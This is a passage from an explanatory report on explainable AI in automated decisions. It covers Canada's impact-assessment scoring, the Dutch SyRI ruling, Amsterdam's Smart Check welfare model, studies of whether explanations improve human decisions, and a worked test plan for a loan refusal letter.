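The percentage puts the system at one of four levels. The consequences are in the Secretariat's rules for federal departments, and the main ones are the same in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2023 and in the draft of its 2025 revision:

| Level | Score | Explanation owed | Who makes the final decision |
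|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | A general explanation, published online | The system may |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The general explanation, plus an individual one for anyone refused a benefit or service | The system may |
| III, high | 51–75% | As for level II | A person |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | As for level II | A person |

Explanation requirements therefore increase from level I to level II. Above that, a higher score brings more human involvement and more senior approval, but no deeper explanation. Under the draft revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), an individual explanation must give the principal factors behind the output, which could include the weights of certain factors, and describe how officials used the output. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated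 Decision-Making* confirms that the rules also cover decisions a person makes with a system's help, even if the system only gives an officer a score or a summary. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the rules by having a person genuinely decide, whereas a British lender can avoid Article 22C that way.

Linking explanation to impact is a good idea, but the scoring has some odd effects. Suppose a department's raw score is 48, or 28% of the maximum, which puts the system at level II. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the system drops to level I. The directive then no longer requires the department to give individual explanations to people the system refuses, though other laws may. Some of the mitigation questions ask whether the system produces reasons for its decisions and whether people can challenge them. A department could therefore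 earn points for being able to explain its decisions and use those points to avoid the requirement to explain them.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions a team that has never looked into a danger scores as if the danger were small. The questions on impact are worth at most 52 points, compared with 55 for questions about data.

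### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, shows what can happen when a state won't explain how a system works. Under a law that took effect in 2014, public bodies could combine their records, such as those on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts. Software compared these records with a risk model and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The government used SyRI in neighbourhoods with many poor residents and did not tell people that the software had flagged them.

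A group of civil rights organisations, joined by a trade union federation and two well-known writers, sued the state over SyRI. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that disclosure would allow people to change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also said that SyRI was simpler than its critics feared and only compared facts in existing records.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to check to strike the required fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion into private life. The court could not verify the government's description of what SyRI did, because the government had kept the model secret.

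Secrecy also made it hard to check whether SyRI treated groups unfairly. The court saw a risk that the system would make unintended connections based on low income or a migrant background, especially since the government had used it only in what it called problem areas, but did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. Nobody outside the government could check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. A letter to each person the software had flagged would have helped, but it would not have shown whether the model flagged migrants more often than other people with similar records. To find that out, an independent reviewer would have needed the model and the results for whole neighbourhoods. If the government was worried that people would game the system, it could have arranged the review in confidence.

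The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment did not create a general duty to publish algorithms. It concerned a law about government surveillance, so it would not apply straightforwardly to a private lender.

### Whether assessments change designs

It is hard to know how often an assessment improves a system, because nobody sees what the team would have built without one. Published assessments at least show how much thought went into them. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of government employees' pay problems, some of which are more than a year old. The assistant had a raw score of 54 and a final score of 46 on an earlier version of the assessment tool, which put it at level II.

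The department consulted the staff who would use the assistant and explained why existing methods weren't keeping up. Its answers about the people waiting for their pay are much less detailed. It rated the effect on rights as "little to no impact", and its only explanation was one sentence saying there were no effects. When asked about health and wellbeing, it described how the assistant would make its staff's work less tedious. It also expected little or no effect on anyone's economic interests, which is surprising for a system that helps decide what people are paid. The answers read as if the team had already decided to go ahead, though they may be defensible, since staff make every decision and can correct mistakes.

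A low score can also end the process early. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise claims gives a score of 30, which is level I. Under the rules at the time, the department did not have to get a peer review, notify claimants or analyse how different groups might fare, even though that analysis could have shown that the score was too low.

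Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Canadian officials have repeatedly revised the assessment's criteria and scoring, so they have evidently seen weaknesses themselves. The draft 2025 revision would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendments of June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. These changes improve the procedure, but they are not yet evidence that the systems are better.

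Some organisations skip the assessment. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) that Dutch government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used, four years after the SyRI judgment.

Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model called Smart Check after assessing its effects on applicants. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city built the model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, left out sensitive characteristics and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so developers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model instead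 wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers.

The bias occurred even though the model was interpretable. The project continued despite the council's objections, and officials stopped it only after measuring the errors for each group on real cases and comparing them with what the model was supposed to achieve. The lender could do the same by deciding before launch how large a gap in false refusals it would accept and who must withdraw the model if the gap is larger.

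## Testing whether the explanations work

Amsterdam's officials discovered Smart Check's bias by running it on real applications and counting its errors. An organisation can test its explanations similarly, by giving them to people and counting what those people get right. Researchers seldom do this. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian on a keyword search that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and interpretability. Only 128 of them (0.7%) included a study with people. The search may have missed some papers, but it would have had to miss a great many for such studies to be common.

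### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort tests into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. At the invented lender, loan officers would decide applications with and without the model's reasons, and refused applicants would decide whether to challenge their own refusals. Such tests are slow and expensive, but only they can directly support a claim that explanations improve lending decisions or help people overturn bad ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to include human-written explanations as a baseline, so the lender could compare its automated letters with letters written by an experienced loan officer.

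In a human-grounded test, people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The participants don't need to be customers or staff, so it's easier to recruit enough of them. Such a test can show that people understand one letter better than another, but not that they would use that understanding when their own loan was at stake.

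A functionally grounded test measures a proxy for an explanation's quality without human participants. The proxy might be the number of rules in a model or the result of a deletion test. Such a test can show that an explanation is short or faithful, but it supports a claim about people only if earlier experiments have connected the proxy with what people understand or do. For example, the fact that a model has only three rules isn't enough to conclude that borrowers will understand it.

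A lender could reasonably start with the cheap checks to find letters that give the wrong reasons, then test the remaining letters on people. If it buys explanation software, it should ask the supplier which level of test supports each claim in the brochure.

### What to measure

| Measure | Question | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the person predict what the system will do? | Describe a new applicant and ask whether the model would approve the loan |
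| Appropriate reliance | Does the person follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | Give loan officers past cases whose outcomes the lender knows |
| Error detection | Does the person notice a mistake? | Plant a wrong fact or an unsound reason |
| Success in contesting | Can the person get a wrong decision reversed? | Follow each challenge from the letter to the reviewer's decision |
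| Perceived fairness | Does the person think the decision and the procedure were fair? | Ask them |

Describing reliance takes two figures, how often people accept a system's correct recommendations and how often they accept its wrong ones, because overall agreement can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 past cases, and the model's recommendation is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. She is right in 76 + 6 = 82 cases, two more than the model alone. With explanations, she accepts 79 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones, so she is right in 79 + 2 = 81 cases. Her agreement with the model has risen from 90% to 97%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

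Whether applicants can overturn a wrong refusal depends on the lender's reviewers as well as its letters. If 80% of wrongly refused applicants notice the mistake, 75% of those challenge it, and reviewers reverse 70% of the challenged decisions, 42% of the wrong refusals end in approval. A better letter could improve the first two rates, but reviewers would still reject 30% of the valid challenges.

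### Clearer models and missed mistakes

Some of the best-known experiments appear in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan model, gave each input a weight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the weights, and the model used either two features of an apartment or eight.

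People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Most participants would have done better if they had followed the model instead of adjusting its predictions.

The model also made a planted mistake by adding $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

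The most likely reason is that participants had too much to look at. When the researchers added a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the mistake better in an experiment that asked for their own estimates before introducing the model. A lender's software could use both ideas by warning the loan officer when an applicant has no payment history and asking for her first impression before showing her the score.

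### Explanations that make people agree

An explanation should help people more than a simpler aid does, such as the AI's answer with a confidence score. Bansal, Wu and colleagues made this comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). About 100 people in each group judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

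On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

The overall figures hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

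Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they agreed with an AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing it.

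| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

People who had to think first copied the AI's mistakes less often, but they still did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who had no AI. No group saw a suggestion without an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 8% shows the combined harm of a wrong suggestion and its explanation, and the experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed. Thinking first helped more consistently among participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, so a lender that tried this should check whether it helps all of its loan officers.

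### What the newer evidence adds

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. To compare studies that used different tasks, a meta-analysis of this kind calculates

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Giving people an AI's prediction and an explanation had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations compared with giving them no help, but only 0.09 compared with giving them the prediction alone. On a test where scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prediction and explanation together would raise the average score by about five points, and the explanation would account for about one of those points.

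Even that small gain may be an overestimate. In studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with unclear methods for assigning people to groups, the effect was 0.28. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant. Designers therefore can't assume that a particular type of explanation will work.

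These figures are a good reason to doubt that explanations generally make professionals more accurate. They are much weaker evidence about refusal letters. A refused applicant wants to know whether the lender used a wrong fact or an indefensible rule, not to predict defaults better than the model. None of the averages measures whether an explanation helps her find out.

Explanations help with some tasks. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Participants received no AI help, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and the explanations improved their performance. Perhaps the explanations gave these readers medical information they lacked, whereas someone reading a beer review already knows what the words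 mean.

Well-written arguments are riskier. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which participants relied more on an AI's predictions when they read a language model's arguments for those predictions. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, so their decisions became no more accurate on average. They also took longer to decide.

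Professionals may react less strongly to explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which clinicians estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy had progressed. They worked alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose, but for some this may have been simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

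*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar design, revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages to separate their effects. A lender that copies this design should have some loan officers do the last stage without explanations. If their confidence rises as much as that of the officers who see explanations, practice is the more likely cause.

Most experiments are also too short to show the effects of daily use. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), studies of people working with AI typically last one session and give participants no practice and no feedback on their results. A loan officer who sees which borrowers default might learn when to distrust the model, or she might stop reading its explanations after a month. Field trials long enough to show which happens appear to be rare.

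### Design principles without user tests

Meske and colleagues want language models to explain to professionals why a recommendation makes sense. They turned that proposal into ten design principles and illustrated them with five mock-up screens. The interviews behind the principles are evidence of what nurses and AI experts think current explanations lack, but they don't show that a nurse using the finished screens would catch more wrong doses. The results on persuasive explanations make it more urgent to test this, because a fluent medical argument for the wrong dose could be harder to reject than a list of numbers.

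Many published principles, including the British ones, have this weakness. The 2019 citizens' juries voted on what they wanted from imaginary systems, but nobody tested whether the jurors could use an actual explanation. Principles can still be worth following without such evidence. For example, people should be told whom to ask for a review of a decision because they are owed that information, whether or not it improves their test scores. But a claim that a principle helps people understand or contest decisions is a prediction and should be tested.

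### How decision recipients respond

Most participants in these experiments could accept or overrule an AI's advice, but people affected by someone else's decision can only object to it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied people in this position, using loan approvals. According to the summary in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), explanations and the chance to contest a decision both had significant effects on how fair people thought it was, while human oversight made very little difference.

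The participants dealt with the system only once, and their perception of fairness doesn't show that the system was fair. A lender could make a refusal feel fairer without correcting any mistakes. The finding about oversight is still useful, because companies often reassure customers that a person is involved. Yurrita and colleagues also argue that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and that they need explanations to build those arguments.

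Explanations can also make people less likely to catch mistakes. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, people who could see the exact decision rule objected less to bad reasoning. Similarly, people who saw the apartment model's weights corrected it less. The participants in the credit experiment may have checked only that the algorithm had followed its rule, but Belton and colleagues also suggest that the extra information may have made the mistake harder to notice. A shorter letter might make mistakes easier to see, but it would still have to give readers a reason to question the rule.

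### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

People's opinions of an explanation are often a misleading guide to how much it helps them, though asking for opinions is much easier than testing what people can do with the explanation. In the beer experiment, 70% of participants who saw highlighted phrases chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the highlights didn't make participants significantly more accurate. In the meal experiment, people dealt best with the AI's mistakes when they used the designs they trusted and liked least.

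People's confidence is also an unreliable measure of whether an explanation works. In the credit experiment, extra information about the algorithm raised people's confidence but on average worsened their judgement. A lender that used a satisfaction survey to choose between two letters could easily pick the one that left more mistakes unchallenged.

Ratings can still show that a letter is insulting, frightening or too long to finish. The lender should collect them for that purpose, but not use them to decide whether the letter passes the test.

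### A test plan for the loan letter

The lender may have to do some testing anyway. Belton and colleagues point out that the UK's Consumer Duty, a set of rules for financial firms, requires those firms to test and monitor, where appropriate, the effect of what they send to customers. The lender could run the following human-grounded test online.

The lender recruits people who have applied for credit in the past two years, making sure to include people whom a lender refused, tenants, people under 30 and people who find official letters difficult. It divides them at random into three groups. The first receives the old letter with its vague list of factors, the second receives the good letter, and the third receives the good letter plus the closing question about what might lead a sensible person to a different decision.

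The number of people in each group depends on the smallest improvement that the lender cares about. For two comparisons (the good letter against the old one, and the good letter with and without the question), the lender needs about

n = 9.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who answer correctly in the two groups being compared. The 9.5 gives the lender an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at a significance threshold adjusted for two comparisons. To detect a rise from 50% to 65%, the lender needs 202 people in each group. Recruiting 240 per group, or 720 across all three groups, allows for dropouts.

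Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a test that put 2,215 people in each of four groups in order to detect a difference of five percentage points. The researchers also counted unfinished answers as wrong. The lender should do the same, because otherwise a confusing letter could score well if its weaker readers gave up.

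Each participant plays the part of three applicants, in random order. For each one, the participant receives a folder with a payslip, a tenancy agreement and bank records, followed by a letter refusing the loan:

- In the sound refusal, the applicant earns £40,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has missed one payment. The folder agrees with the lender's data.
- In the refusal with a wrong fact, the lender's data are the same but the folder contradicts them. Half the participants find that they have lived at the address for nine years, and the other half that they earn £68,000. With either correction, the score would be 1.4 and the lender would have approved the loan.
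- In the refusal with unsound reasoning, the applicant earns £50,000 and missed one payment while in hospital. The lender's data are accurate, but the model took no account of the reason. Without the missed payment, this applicant's score would also be 1.4.

Participants accept or challenge each refusal and give their reasons. The lender includes the sound refusal because otherwise someone who challenged everything would get full marks. It varies which fact is wrong because, as Huang and Grote observe, mistakes in people's data tend to be random, and a letter that exposed only mistakes about income would be of limited use. Before the test, the review team should agree that it would approve the applicant who had been in hospital. If it wouldn't, the lender shouldn't count a challenge to that refusal as the right answer.

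After these decisions, so as not to give participants hints, the lender asks five questions about the sound refusal:

1. Did a member of staff review your application before the lender refused it? (No.)
2. Would the lender have approved the loan if you had missed no payments and everything else had stayed the same? (No.)
3. Another applicant has also lived at one address for two years, has missed no payments and earns £52,000. Would the model approve the loan? (Yes.)
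4. Where did the record of your missed payment come from? (A credit agency.)
5. What should you do if one of the facts is wrong? (Contact the lending review team.)

Every question has "The letter doesn't say" as a possible answer, which should reduce guessing. The third question is the best test of understanding because participants have to work out the answer from the letter's statement that someone with no missed payments would have needed about £49,800.

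Before anyone takes part, the lender writes down its pass marks and dates the document. It might decide to adopt the good letter only if:

- at least 80% of its readers answer four of the five questions correctly;
- at least 85% challenge the refusal with the wrong fact and identify that fact;
- at least 65% challenge the hospital refusal and mention the hospital stay, and significantly more do so than with the old letter;
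- no more than 30% challenge the sound refusal.

The last mark is lenient because an unnecessary challenge takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas a missed one can leave an applicant without a loan. These numbers are judgements, and another lender might choose differently, but it must choose before seeing the results. It should also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. If 150 of 202 people challenge the hospital refusal, the share is 74%, with a margin of error of about six points. That clears a mark of 65% even after subtracting the margin. A result of 67% would clear it only if the lender had agreed to ignore the margin.

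If the letter fails, the lender rewrites it and tests it on new people. If it passes, the lender gives the participants' written challenges to its reviewers without telling them which refusals contain mistakes. This tests whether the reviewers find the mistakes and reverse those refusals.

Imaginary refusals can't show how people behave when they need the money. Someone who has just been refused a car loan may read every line of the letter or may throw it away. Once the letter is in use, the lender could therefore test two versions by sending each to a random half of refused applicants. Both versions must meet the legal minimum, which rules out the old letter, and the lender can't plant mistakes in real decisions. It can count challenges and reversals, and check the files of some applicants who never complained. If mistakes are as common in those files as in the files of people who did complain,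 the letter isn't helping the people affected by mistakes to come forward.

### What an auditor can check without users

An auditor without time to recruit participants can still find many faults. Phillips and colleagues treat an explanation's accuracy as separate from its meaning to an audience, and the auditor can test much of that accuracy from the lender's records.

He draws a random sample of refusal letters, reruns the model on the logged inputs and compares the resulting reasons with those in the letters. If none of 60 letters contains a wrong reason, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the letters contain one. When no errors are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters checked, so a limit of 1% would require 300 letters without a mistake. He can also run every piece of advice through the model to check that an applicant who followed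 it would get the loan.

Next, he compares the letters. Two applicants with the same data should receive the same reasons. If nearly every letter gives income as the main reason, he should find out whether income mattered most in all those decisions or whether the software tends to print that reason regardless of the case. He can also ring the number in the letter to check whether the person who answers can explain a refusal and start a review.

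An auditor assessing the content of the letters could borrow questions from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts to assess explanations of credit decisions under the GDPR. Its questions included whether an explanation gave the person enough information to understand the reasons, contest the decision effectively, and check that it was lawful and fair under other laws. One of the explanations was a rule with conditions such as "checking_account <= 0.16". An auditor could see, without testing it on borrowers, that few of them would understand that condition.

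His own reading is less reliable when a letter seems clear, because he already knows how the model works. He should ask for the lender's test with users and check when the pass marks were set, who took part, how many people dropped out and whether the lender changed the letter afterwards. Without such a test, he can report that the letters are accurate and the phone line works, but he has no evidence that applicants understand the letters.
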